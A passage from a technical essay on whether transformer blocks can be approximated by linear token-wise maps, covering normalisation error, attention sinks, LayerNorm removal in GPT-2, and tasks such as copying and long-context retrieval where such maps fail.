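They suggest that many layers focus in similar ways but make partly different errors, which cancel when the layers' outputs are combined. Averaging L independent errors divides the variance by L. If layers work like this, removing one of 32 would raise the part of the loss caused by these errors by only about 3%, and removing one of 80 would raise it by about 1%. Each block would look more replaceable in a deeper model, even if its nonlinearity was essential to what the layers do together. This would also explain why deletion and linear replacement have similar effects in the 70B model.

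### Training

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, found that linearity increases with training. By linearity they mean the straightness of a token's path through the model, which they measure with a line-shape score. Let $u_\ell$ be the change that layer ℓ makes to a token's vector, rescaled to length 1. The score for a model with L layers is

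$$\text{LSS} = \frac{L}{\lVert u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if all the changes point the same way and higher if the path bends. Two equal steps at a right angle give 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.

Nonlinear layers can produce a straight path. If every layer added ‖x‖x to the vector x, each path would be straight, but doubling x would quadruple the update. Conversely, twelve layers that each rotate the plane by 30 degrees are exactly linear, but together they return every vector to where it started, so the score is infinite.

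Over 1,200 benchmark prompts, the score averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in the same kinds of model with random weights. Paths in Pythia 12B also became straighter during training. The difference is consistent, but the paths in trained models are still far from straight. In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.025 between the steps of different layers, while perpendicular steps would score about 5.7. Raw scores are also misleading across model sizes, because the score for perpendicular steps is √L for L layers, which is 3.5 in a 12-layer model and 8.9 in an 80-layer one. Dividing the score by √L makes the comparison fairer.

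Aubry and colleagues' second measurement is closer to a fitted matrix. They computed the ordinary Jacobian of each layer's update, without the residual connection, and measured coupling, which is how well the directions that one Jacobian stretches most also describe another. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling started low and rose throughout training, especially between neighbouring layers. In a regression across more than 30 models, average coupling predicted benchmark scores with an R² of 0.8. It was a better predictor than parameter count, depth or vector length.

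Trained models also showed coupling between the Jacobians of different tokens. This is encouraging for a fixed matrix, which has to treat all tokens alike. But coupled Jacobians can stretch the same directions by different amounts. For example, diag(2, 1) and diag(20, 3) are perfectly coupled. Coupling also covers only the directions that are stretched most, and the Jacobians include the feed-forward network.

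Aubry and colleagues explain the straighter paths by approximating each layer's update as its Jacobian times the input vector. If all layers share the same Jacobian and the input is one of its eigenvectors, the path is straight and the vector grows exponentially. However, an ordinary Jacobian times its input can be very different from the update. For the first token, for example, the norm-attention block's Jacobian times the input is zero, because normalisation removes scale. This makes the explanation doubtful, but the measurements of coupling and straightness don't depend on it.

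Razzhigaev and colleagues found that their linearity score with the residual connection fell during pretraining. This appears to be the opposite trend, but the score falls whenever updates grow relative to the stream. Aubry and colleagues found that token vectors grow exponentially with depth in most trained models, while the steps in untrained models are about equally long. With equal, uncorrelated steps, as in the idealised stream of Gahtan and colleagues, the stream entering layer 32 explains 97% of the variance of the stream leaving it. If an uncorrelated update instead lengthens the stream by 4.5% in that layer, the share is 1/1.045², or 92%. Training can therefore both lower this score and straighten the paths without making any block's update harder or easier to predict.

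## Separate the nonlinearity of normalisation from that of attention weights

A matrix that predicts a block's update to each token from that token's vector alone can do badly for three reasons. Normalisation divides vectors of different sizes by different numbers, the attention weights change with the text, and the update contains other tokens' vectors, which are not part of the matrix's input. We can calculate how much error each cause produces under a few simplifying assumptions, and estimate it in a real model by freezing one part of the block at a time and refitting the matrix.

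### Vectors of different lengths

RMSNorm with equal gains turns x into u = x/r(x), where r(x) is the root mean square of the entries of x. The linear fit has to recover u from x = ru. Because rescaling x does not change u, no matrix can do this exactly unless r is the same for every token.

Suppose that r is independent of the direction u, and that the directions are evenly spread, so they average zero. The two matrices in the least-squares solution are then

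$$C_{XX} = E[r^2]\,E[uu^\top], \qquad C_{YX} = E[r]\,E[uu^\top],$$

and the best matrix is a scalar matrix:

$$W = cI, \qquad c = \frac{E[r]}{E[r^2]}.$$

It predicts cru where the truth is u, so the relative squared error is

$$E\big[(1 - cr)^2\big] = 1 - \frac{E[r]^2}{E[r^2]}.$$

Let v be the standard deviation of r divided by its mean. Then $E[r^2] = E[r]^2(1 + v^2)$, and

$$\text{relative squared error} = \frac{v^2}{1 + v^2}.$$

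This is about 1% for v = 0.1, 4% for v = 0.2, 20% for v = 0.5 and 50% for v = 1. Moderate differences in length therefore cause little error. For example, if half the vectors have r = 1 and half have r = 3, then v = 0.5 and c = 0.4. The predictions are 0.4 and 1.2 times the correct length, so the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.2.

The derivation assumes that the directions average to zero, but they don't otherwise have to be evenly spread. Learned gains don't change the result because they multiply the target and the prediction in the same way.

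*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) derives the same constant c, with an extra weighting for the gains, and uses it to replace normalisation with a fixed rescaling. The more obvious constant 1/E[r], the reciprocal of the average size, has a larger relative error because it makes the longest vectors much too long. Its error is v², which is 25% for v = 0.5, compared with 20% for c.

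### A few enormous vectors

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the standard deviation LayerNorm divides by in GPT-2 varies little from one text to another. The exceptions are the first token and end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. These tokens are often attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention whatever their content. Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head must attend to some token even when none is relevant.

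The extra length comes from a few entries of the vector, known as massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network of the second layer creates them, and they stay in the residual stream until the feed-forward network of the 31st of 32 layers cancels them. In each of seven models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in a text. Full stops and newlines can produce them too, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, much as a first token has to.

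Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry of the vector entering a feed-forward network triggers massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is entry 894 of the 2,048 that enter the second feed-forward network. In one random text, this entry was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. The network's output grows roughly with the square of a large value there, so the largest output entries can reach about 400. When they fed the network random vectors, moving the largest value to entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other entries did not. They confirmed the pattern in six models. They also dispute the part of Sun and colleagues' explanation that treats the network's activation function as close to the identity for these tokens, because this held approximately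 in only one of the six models.

The length formula shows how much one such vector can increase the error. The average lengths reported earlier for Llama 2 7B were 932 for first tokens and 47 for ordinary ones. Even if all ordinary tokens had exactly the same length, one first token in a sequence of 2,048 would raise v to 0.41 and the relative error to 15%. In 20-token sentences, v would be 2.1 and the error 82%, and the best scalar would make ordinary vectors less than a tenth as long as they should be.

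A full matrix can avoid most of this error, because the enormous vectors all point in nearly the same direction. The matrix can shrink that direction by a factor of about 20 and treat the rest normally. If ordinary tokens vary equally in all 4,096 directions, the error in the long sequence falls from 15% to about 0.02%. But if 10% of their variance lies along the sink direction, the error is still about 6%. In both cases, the coefficients for that direction are fitted partly or mostly to the sinks, so they will be wrong for ordinary tokens.

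Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, replaced one token of a text with an end-of-sequence marker in small Pythia models they had trained. The marker became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on where they put it. It is safer to identify unusual tokens by the length of their vectors than by their position.

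Massive activations also interfere with fits trained by gradient descent. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next token from the internal vectors of a Qwen model with a billion parameters. From layer 8 to layer 28, the probes did worse than assigning every token the same probability. Rescaling each entry of the vectors to a standard size mostly fixed this, although it doesn't change what a linear probe can express.

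Some newer models have weaker sinks because they multiply attention's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the token's own vector. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which gating reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and note that Qwen3-Next uses such gates. Gating helps a linear fit by making the vectors vary less in length, but it also adds another nonlinear function for the matrix to approximate.

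Attention sinks can exist without very large activations. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their normalisation. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, was 46.0%. Normalising each sub-module's output as well reduced the largest activation to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function applied to each entry reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1. A change that makes normalisation easier to fit can therefore leave attention as concentrated as before.

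### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Heimersheim replaced LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small with a fixed affine map that divides by an average standard deviation instead of each token's own. When he replaced every LayerNorm at once, the loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN. The model recovered when he removed the LayerNorms gradually while fine-tuning. He gave first tokens and end-of-text tokens their own larger constant and removed these exceptions last. He also found that the values were more sensitive to the change than the queries and keys. After about 500 million tokens of fine-tuning, the loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm.

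Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They removed LayerNorm first from the feed-forward networks, then from the queries and keys, then the values, and finally the model's output, each time freezing the divisor at its current average. They also penalised differences in standard deviation between tokens, which made training more stable.

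Kanavalau and colleagues used a simpler schedule, blending all the internal LayerNorms into fixed maps at the same time. They kept the final LayerNorm because it stops the model from lowering its loss just by making its output scores larger. The table gives the loss on held-out web text after fine-tuning.

| Model | LayerNorm kept | All LayerNorm removed (Baroni and colleagues) | Internal LayerNorm removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
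|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 |

The increases are small, between 0.004 and 0.067, but Baroni and colleagues could not close the gap with longer fine-tuning. Their largest model also failed badly on a few texts. On the Pile, a more varied collection, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned model with LayerNorm. Its median loss was close to that of the original GPT-2 XL, so a very few sequences caused the difference. When Baroni and colleagues removed sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, such as control characters, the average fell to 2.40. This looks like the usual weakness of a linear fit outside the range of its data, since dividing by a fixed number leaves an unusually long vector unusually long.

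The results show that GPT-2 can learn to do without LayerNorm, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. But the results do not show that normalisation was nearly linear in the original model, and Heimersheim's failed attempt to replace every LayerNorm at once is evidence that it was not. The models also changed during fine-tuning in a way that makes a fixed divisor more accurate. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. This change reduces v in the length formula. The penalty encouraged it, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty.

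The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, another sign that sinks don't depend entirely on long vectors.

Baroni and colleagues then tested whether LayerNorm had been the main obstacle to linear approximations of the model. Activation patching measures the effect of an internal vector by copying it from one run of the model into another. Attribution patching estimates this effect from derivatives, which is much faster but accurate only if the rest of the model responds almost linearly. Many researchers blamed LayerNorm for the errors in these estimates. Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods in GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts about who gives something to whom, patching the residual stream before each layer.

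Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. The average change per layer was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), where positive numbers mean improvement. Baroni and colleagues infer that other nonlinear parts cause the errors. These could be softmax or the feed-forward networks, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects because each patch passes through every later layer. The experiment also covers only one task in one small model.

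### Information from other tokens

Even with fixed attention weights and no normalisation error, a token-wise map misses what the update takes from other tokens. Suppose that a head gives each token a weight a on itself and divides the rest evenly among n − 1 other tokens. Write $z_j = W_{VO}\,n_j$ for the vector that token j contributes. The update is then

$$\Delta_i = a\,z_i + \frac{1-a}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} z_j.$$

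Suppose also that the vectors $z_j$ average zero, are independent of each other and all have variance S. The token's own part has variance a²S. The others each contribute $(1-a)^2S/(n-1)^2$, and there are n − 1 of them, so together they contribute $(1-a)^2S/(n-1)$. Given the normalised vector $n_i$, a matrix can reproduce the token's own part exactly. It can't predict anything about the rest, so

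$$R^2 = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2/(n-1)}.$$

With a = 0.5 and n = 11, the two parts are 0.25 and 0.025, and R² is 0.91. Half of the attention goes to the ten other tokens, but their vectors largely cancel. With a = 0.1 and n = 2, the parts are 0.01 and 0.81, and R² is 0.01. The token-wise map then explains almost none of the variance, even though the head is perfectly linear in the vectors of the two tokens together.

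If the matrix takes raw vectors as input, the normalisation error also affects the token's own part. Under both sets of assumptions, this multiplies R² by 1/(1 + v²). In the first example, v = 0.5 would reduce R² from 0.91 to 0.73.

Correlations between tokens in real text can raise or lower R². They may raise it because a token's vector can help to predict its neighbours, but if the neighbours resemble each other, their contributions no longer cancel, which can lower R².

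Sinks can make attention easier to fit, even though their long vectors make normalisation harder to fit. If a sink contributes the same vector in every text and always gets the same weight, the constant b absorbs its contribution. For example, if a head sees 12 tokens and gives a weight of 0.1 to the current token, 0.8 to a sink and 0.01 to each of the other ten, R² is 0.91 by the same calculation. If the head instead spread the remaining 0.9 evenly over the other 11 tokens, R² would be only 0.12.

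### Weights that vary

The calculation so far assumes that the weights never change, so it describes mixing between tokens rather than nonlinearity. Now let a vary from token to token, independently of the vectors. The best matrix can use only its average, and

$$R^2 = \frac{E[a]^2}{E[a^2] + E[(1-a)^2]/(n-1)}.$$

Suppose n is 11 and a is 0.1 for half the tokens and 0.9 for the other half. The average of a is still 0.5, but E[a²] and E[(1 − a)²] are both 0.41 instead of 0.25, so R² falls from 0.91 to 0.55. The whole drop comes from changes in the attention weights, since the average amount of mixing is the same.

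In a real head, the weights aren't independent of the vectors, so a nonlinear regressor could recover some of this loss.

### When the query cancels

A token's vector affects its attention weights mainly through the query. In one case, this effect disappears. Suppose that each score is a sum of three terms, one for the query, one for the key and one for the distance between the tokens:

$$s_{ij} = \beta_i + \kappa_j + \lambda_{i-j}.$$

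The query term is the same for every token that i attends to, so it cancels in the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}\, e^{\kappa_j + \lambda_{i-j}}}{e^{\beta_i} \sum_{m \le i} e^{\kappa_m + \lambda_{i-m}}} = \frac{e^{\kappa_j + \lambda_{i-j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\kappa_m + \lambda_{i-m}}}.$$

For example, the scores 0, 1 and 3 give the same weights as 5, 6 and 8. A head like this favours certain tokens and distances, whatever the current token's query is. Its weights can still change with the text, because the key terms do. The current token also affects the weights through its own key, which helps determine how much it attends to itself.

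Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, tested how well such sums describe the scores in a Llama model. They fitted the three terms to each head's table of scores by least squares. The sums had a correlation of 0.865 with the real scores, which means they explain about 75% of the variance.

This doesn't mean the weights are 75% independent of the query, because the correlation includes the effect of the query term, which softmax discards. If the query term made up three quarters of the variance and the rest were unpredictable, the correlation would be 0.866, but the sum would not help predict the weights. Softmax also magnifies the remaining errors. If a score is too high by 1, the token's weight relative to the others is too high by a factor of 2.7. A better test would subtract each row's average from the scores before computing the correlation,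 or compare the attention weights directly.

Han and Ji also report correlations of 0.947 and 0.959, but for a different kind of sum. There, one term depends on the query and the distance, and the other on the query and the key:

$$s_{ij} \approx f(q_i,\, i-j) + g(q_i,\, k_j).$$

The query appears in both terms, so it doesn't cancel. These results support Han and Ji's main claim, that position and content contribute nearly separately to the score, but they are not evidence that the weights are independent of the query.

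### Nearly uniform attention

Weights also barely depend on the query if they are all about equal. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, prove that this has to happen in some sense when the scores are bounded. If every score lies between −B and B, then in a text of L tokens

$$\frac{e^{-2B}}{L} \le a_{ij} \le \frac{e^{2B}}{L}.$$

All the weights therefore shrink in proportion to 1/L. For B = 1, each weight is between 0.14 and 7.4 times the uniform weight, 1/L. For B = 5, the upper limit is about 22,000 times the uniform weight. This limit has no effect in a text of 1,000 tokens, where even a weight of 1 is only 1,000 times the uniform weight. A head can stay selective in long texts if its scores are large enough.

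Mudarisov and colleagues also examined the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on passages from *War and Peace*. They took the tokens with the largest weights and measured how far their weighted sum lay from the remaining tokens. When the selection grew to about 6% of the text, the distances were statistically indistinguishable from those expected for a random selection. They interpret this as a sign that attention then behaves as if it were uniform. But the comparison pools all the heads, so it could hide a few very selective ones, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that the weights are equal.

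Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, measured the cosine similarity between keys and queries in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. They excluded the first token as an attention sink, and the remaining similarities fell in a fairly narrow range around zero. They proved that, for much of this range, keeping a uniform random sample of tokens is a near-optimal way to approximate attention for a query that isn't yet known.

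That result compares methods of choosing tokens in the worst case, and it doesn't imply that the weights are nearly uniform. Chen and colleagues note that 128-entry keys and queries often have lengths of 15 to 20. When both have length 15, a difference of 0.3 in cosine changes the score by 6 and the attention weight by a factor of about 400. The sample size in their bound grows exponentially with these lengths. For the cosine ranges they typically observed, it would be on the order of 150,000 tokens, more than many prompts contain.

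A token-wise map would also fit truly uniform attention poorly. Setting a = 1/n in the formula for fixed weights gives R² = 1/n, or 0.001 for a text of 1,000 tokens. But the head's output would then have only a thousandth of the variance of a single token's contribution, so a uniform head can have a very low R² and still hardly affect the whole block's score.

### Freeze one part at a time

Three fits, all scored on the same held-out tokens, show how much each cause contributes in a real block.

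1. Fit the update from the raw vector $x_i$. The error includes all three causes.
2. Freeze each token's normalisation factor at its recorded value, so that the matrix receives $x_i/r(x_i)$, and refit. The target is the same as before. The drop in error is the cost of approximating the division.
3. Freeze the attention weights as well. Replace each weight with its average over many texts for the same head and pair of positions, recompute the updates, and refit. Nothing nonlinear is left between the normalised vectors and the new target, so the remaining error comes from other tokens.

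The attention weights have to be replaced with their averages across texts, because using their recorded values would leave the target unchanged. Hassid and colleagues made the same replacement. The averages are meaningful only if the texts are cut to the same length and begin in the same way.

The third fit has a different target with a different variance, so its R² isn't comparable with the others. We should compare mean squared errors, or divide all three errors by the variance of the original updates. The table does this for the head whose weight on the current token is either 0.1 or 0.9, with v = 0.5 and each token's contribution scaled to a variance of 1. The original updates then have a variance of 0.451.

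| Fit | Mean squared error | Share of original variance | Cause of the drop to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | 0.251 | 56% | Normalisation: 11 points |
| Normalisation factors frozen | 0.201 | 45% | Changing attention weights: 39 points |
| Attention weights frozen too | 0.025 | 6% | None: the rest comes from other tokens |

Judging by these numbers, keeping the normalisation step could improve the fit slightly, but a large improvement would require modelling the changes in attention weights.

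The order of freezing makes no difference in this example, but it can in a real block, because the attention weights depend on the same vectors as the normalisation factors. Swapping the second and third steps shows how much the order changes the split between normalisation and attention. The recorded weights also include the effect of normalisation on queries and keys, so the procedure counts that effect as part of attention.

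To test whether the query matters, one can add a fit between the second and third. This fit replaces every query in a head with the head's average query, taken before rotary position encoding, and recomputes the weights and updates. The new weights depend only on keys and distances. If the recomputed updates are close to the originals, the query has little influence in that block, regardless of the correlation between scores and sums.

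Researchers who trace signals through a model often freeze normalisation more crudely, by dividing every vector by the same constant. This changes the update, and a sink's vector then enters the sum at many times its normal size. If the second fit uses this version, the sinks should have a separate constant, as Heimersheim gave them.

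## Find the tokens and tasks on which the linear map fails

Suppose the updates for 2% of tokens depend on information from elsewhere in the text, and a fitted linear map accounts for none of the variance in those updates. If the map accounts for 90% of the variance on all other tokens, and updates vary equally in both groups, the overall R² is still 0.88. Fitting the rare tokens perfectly would raise it only to 0.90.

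Average loss can hide the same kind of failure. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained language models with 340 million parameters that differed only in their attention mechanism. They measured the loss on 16 million tokens of new web text, and separately on the 1.7% of those tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text, such as the second half of an unusual name. The table shows how much higher the loss was with two kinds of linear attention than with softmax, in nats (units of natural logarithm).

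| Tokens | Number | DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated rare pair | 273,070 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Of these, first seen at least 512 tokens back | 46,148 | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| All other tokens | 15,712,918 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

Kimi Delta Attention has a lower average loss than softmax but does clearly worse on distant repeated pairs, which are only 0.3% of the text. DeltaNet's loss on those pairs is 0.46 nats higher than softmax's, which lowers the probability of the right token to about 63% of its softmax value. Both mechanisms can still use earlier tokens through a fixed-size running summary. A token-wise map has no access to earlier tokens, so distant repeated pairs are the first place to look for its errors.

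### Split the errors by token

Recording the squared error of every test token and averaging it within groups can reveal such failures. Dividing each group's average by the variance of all updates, not just the group's own, makes the groups comparable. Multiplying the result by the group's share of test tokens gives its contribution to the total normalised error.

**Token type.** Useful groups include first mentions of rare words, repeated words, later pieces of split words, and punctuation. A rule that Lindqvist and Orvieto use in training can also label tokens automatically. They compute each token's log probability with the full text and with at most 512 tokens of context, then give extra weight to tokens whose log probability is more than 1 nat higher with the full text. Applied to the intact model, this rule marks tokens that depend on distant information. A shorter window would also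 mark tokens that depend on nearer information.

Late tokens have more preceding text to draw on, which may affect the linear map's error. Comparing early and late tokens within the same documents avoids confusing this effect with a difference in subject matter.

**Attention entropy** measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}.$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 if one token gets all the weight and ln n if n tokens share it equally. Low entropy alone doesn't predict failure. A head that gives 95% of its weight to the current token or to an attention sink is easy to fit, while one that gives 95% to a name 300 tokens back is not. A better measure is the total weight on tokens other than the current one and the sink, together with the entropy of that remainder. The hardest case for a token-wise map is a large remainder concentrated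 on one token that changes from text to text.

**Loss increase after replacement.** An average loss increase of 0.08 could mean an increase of 0.08 on every token, or of 4 on 2% of tokens and none on the rest. Sorting tokens by their increase distinguishes these cases. However, the loss may rise at a later token than the one where the map made the error, because later tokens attend to the altered vectors. Using the map at one position at a time, and the real block everywhere else, shows which position is responsible.

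### Two prompts with the same last token

Consider these two prompts:

- Our captain is Maria. The name of our captain is
- Our captain is Peter. The name of our captain is

If each name is a single token, the final "is" has the same position in both prompts. Its input vector to the first layer is also the same, because nothing has yet mixed in information from other tokens. The real block can attend to "Maria" in one prompt and "Peter" in the other, so its updates can differ, but a token-wise map has to return the same Wx + b for both, however well it fits other tokens.

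Suppose the first entry of the update favours "Maria", the second favours "Peter", and the true updates are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The best single prediction is (2, 2), which favours neither name. Its squared error is 8 for each prompt, equal to the variance of the two updates, so R² on this pair is 0. In general, for true updates $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, the mean squared error of a single prediction on the pair is at least $\lVert \Delta_A - \Delta_B \rVert^2 / 4$.

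In later layers the map can succeed if an earlier layer has already copied the name into the vector of "is". Suppose the two vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Multiplying the second entry by 20 for the first output and by −20 for the second, then adding a constant of (2, 2), predicts both updates, (4, 0) and (0, 4), exactly. Because the second entry, which encodes the name, has a variance of only 0.01, a ridge penalty of 0.01 would halve both coefficients and change the predictions to (3, 1) and (1, 3). The right name still has the larger value, but the margin falls from 4 to 2.

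We can therefore test any layer by running both prompts, recording the inputs $x_A$ and $x_B$ at the last token, and comparing $W(x_A - x_B)$ with $\Delta_A - \Delta_B$. The constant $b$ and everything the prompts have in common cancel, so a good score requires $W$ to have the right effect on the name itself.

### Copying and induction

Induction is the simplest repeated form of the two-prompt problem. If a text contains "A B", a second "A" makes "B" likely to follow. In a common arrangement, one attention head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, and a head in a later layer attends to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current one. A token-wise map can at best learn what usually follows "A" in the fitting text, so it would work for "New York" but fail for an invented name. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, describe copying as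 one of the most basic operations of a language model and note that transformers devote many heads to it.

Lindqvist and Orvieto separated the effect of the cue (the preceding token) from that of repetition. For rare tokens that reappeared at least 512 tokens after their first mention, the linear attention models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than softmax's when the preceding token was the same as the first time, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher when it was different. The softmax model's advantage therefore comes mainly from finding an exact match.

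They also gave models the same passage twice in a row and measured how often the most probable token was correct during the repetition. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model scored 95.4% and DeltaNet 56%. DeltaNet could predict about half of the tokens without the first copy, so having it helped very little. After training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% on passages of 4,096 tokens. Its running summary could hold the passage, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use it. A model with all of its attention replaced by token-wise maps could not learn to copy this way, because each prediction would depend only on the current token.

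The choice of prompt affects whether a test reveals the problem. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a different one and checked whether models gave the new answer. With an ordinary question, the softmax model did so in 16.4% of cases and the Kimi Delta Attention model in 14.4%, a gap of 2 percentage points. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%, a gap of 13.5 points.

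Copying can also fail because of a replacement at another token. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocked attention from the words around a name to the name itself and left all other attention in place. Models then often failed to reproduce the name, although the final token could still attend to it. Restoring the blocked attention in one or two layers let those words pick up the necessary information. A linear map could therefore break copying through small errors at the words around the name, which a score for the final token would not capture.

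The exact attention weights matter too. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) found that RecurrentGemma, which combines attention with a recurrent mechanism, had low retrieval accuracy when its attention weights were made binary. At the first step of an answer, the unmodified weights had a large peak on the token the model had to produce next.

### Joining word pieces

Models split many words into pieces, and early layers help put them back together. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied this process in the first attention layer of GPT-2 without running the model on any text. They divided each attention score into six terms that depend on the tokens, their positions or both. One term compares the current token with an earlier one, regardless of position.

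They computed this term for the token "iens" against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the highest value went to "sap", as in "sapiens", and the second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top five included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They then tested how well the term picks out pairs that are common in web text. Head 7 averaged 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly favours copies of the current token.

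Position terms add a preference for nearby tokens, so "iens" attends to a "sap" just before it more than to one far back. The predicted preference was similar to the attention Kamoda and colleagues measured on real text in head 7, but not in head 1, because the token comparison outweighed position there.

Suppose "iens" follows either "sap" or "Al", and the updates in the two cases differ by a vector D. If "sap" comes first 90% of the time, the best token-wise map leaves an average squared error of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times \lVert D \rVert^2 = 0.09\,\lVert D \rVert^2$. If the two are equally common, the error is $0.25\,\lVert D \rVert^2$. Surnames like "Jackson" should therefore be harder than most word endings, because the token before them is less predictable. Grouping tokens by how predictable the previous token is would show this.

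Normalisation causes another exception at the first token, because LayerNorm divides that token's vector by an unusually large number. Some of the token's attention scores are negative before the division, which brings them closer to zero. For example, if a score is −8 when the divisor is 1, it is −2 when the divisor is 4, and the token's attention weight relative to the others is about 400 times as large. Kamoda and colleagues compare the effect to an if-then rule.

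Six of the layer's twelve heads spread attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that decay exponentially, so their combined output resembles a weighted tally of recent tokens. A token-wise map also misses this tally, but the tally changes slowly, so the errors should be similar throughout a passage rather than concentrated on a few tokens.

Kamoda and colleagues studied attention scores, not updates, and only in the smallest GPT-2. Their method relies on the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to its inputs, and models with rotary encoding don't have these vectors. They also don't explain how the preference for nearby tokens switches off for words that need no joining.

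### Instruction vectors

The right answer to the same input can depend on the instruction before it. Given "happy", the right answer is "happier" if the instruction asks for the comparative and "sad" if it asks for the antonym. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) used pairs of tasks like this, along with four BIG-Bench tasks, to test OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters before and after two stages of instruction training.

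The researchers first ran the full prompt and recorded the residual stream at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. Then they ran the query with a filler token in place of the instruction, overwriting the filler's vector at one or two layers with the recorded one. If the correct answer moved up in the model's ranking, the recorded vector must have carried information about the task.

Overwriting two layers together often helped more than the sum of the two separate effects, and the difference was statistically significant across all models and tasks. When the task was to say whether an animal can fly, overwriting layers 3 and 7 together worked well in the smaller models, but overwriting either one alone worked much less well.

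Bigoulaeva and colleagues use "nonlinear" to mean this interaction between layers, and they did not fit a matrix to any block. Their main measure, one divided by the answer's rank, can produce such an interaction even in a purely linear model. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 0, its only strong competitor has 1.5, and each replacement adds 1 to the correct score. Either replacement alone leaves the answer in second place, but both together put it first, even though their effects on the score simply add. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found the interaction in the scores themselves, which is better evidence but doesn't show whether attention, normalisation or the feed-forward networks cause it.

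A linear classifier applied to the recorded vectors identified the instruction's task with over 98% accuracy. The model's computation could still be nonlinear, because later layers can use linearly decodable task information in a nonlinear way.

To see how the 1-billion-parameter models use these vectors, Bigoulaeva and colleagues froze normalisation and the feed-forward networks for each input, much as Golden did, and followed each head's strongest attention link. Early layers used nearly the same heads for different tasks, while later layers used different ones. They conclude that the instruction determines which circuit processes the query, but the details depend on the tracing rule. When they followed the two strongest links instead of one, the sets of active heads for the adjective tasks overlapped by 81% to 91% in the first two layers but only 18% to 27% in layers 4 and 5.

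If instructions do select heads, the same query word needs different updates under different instructions. A matrix can produce those updates only if the word's vector already reflects the instruction in a suitable form. The paired tasks would be good prompts for the difference test described above.

### Long-context retrieval

Replacing attention can leave general knowledge intact and still destroy retrieval. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) replaced attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B with recurrent ones and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. They ranked the heads by how much disabling each one reduced accuracy on a lookup task, which asks for the value that belongs to a given key, and kept only the most important. The table gives average scores relative to the original model, and accuracy on the lookup task.

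| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Lookup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 512 | 101% | 49% | 13.2% |
| 5 of 512 | 100% | 88% | 90.0% |
| 10 of 512 | 101% | 95% | 99.0% |
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

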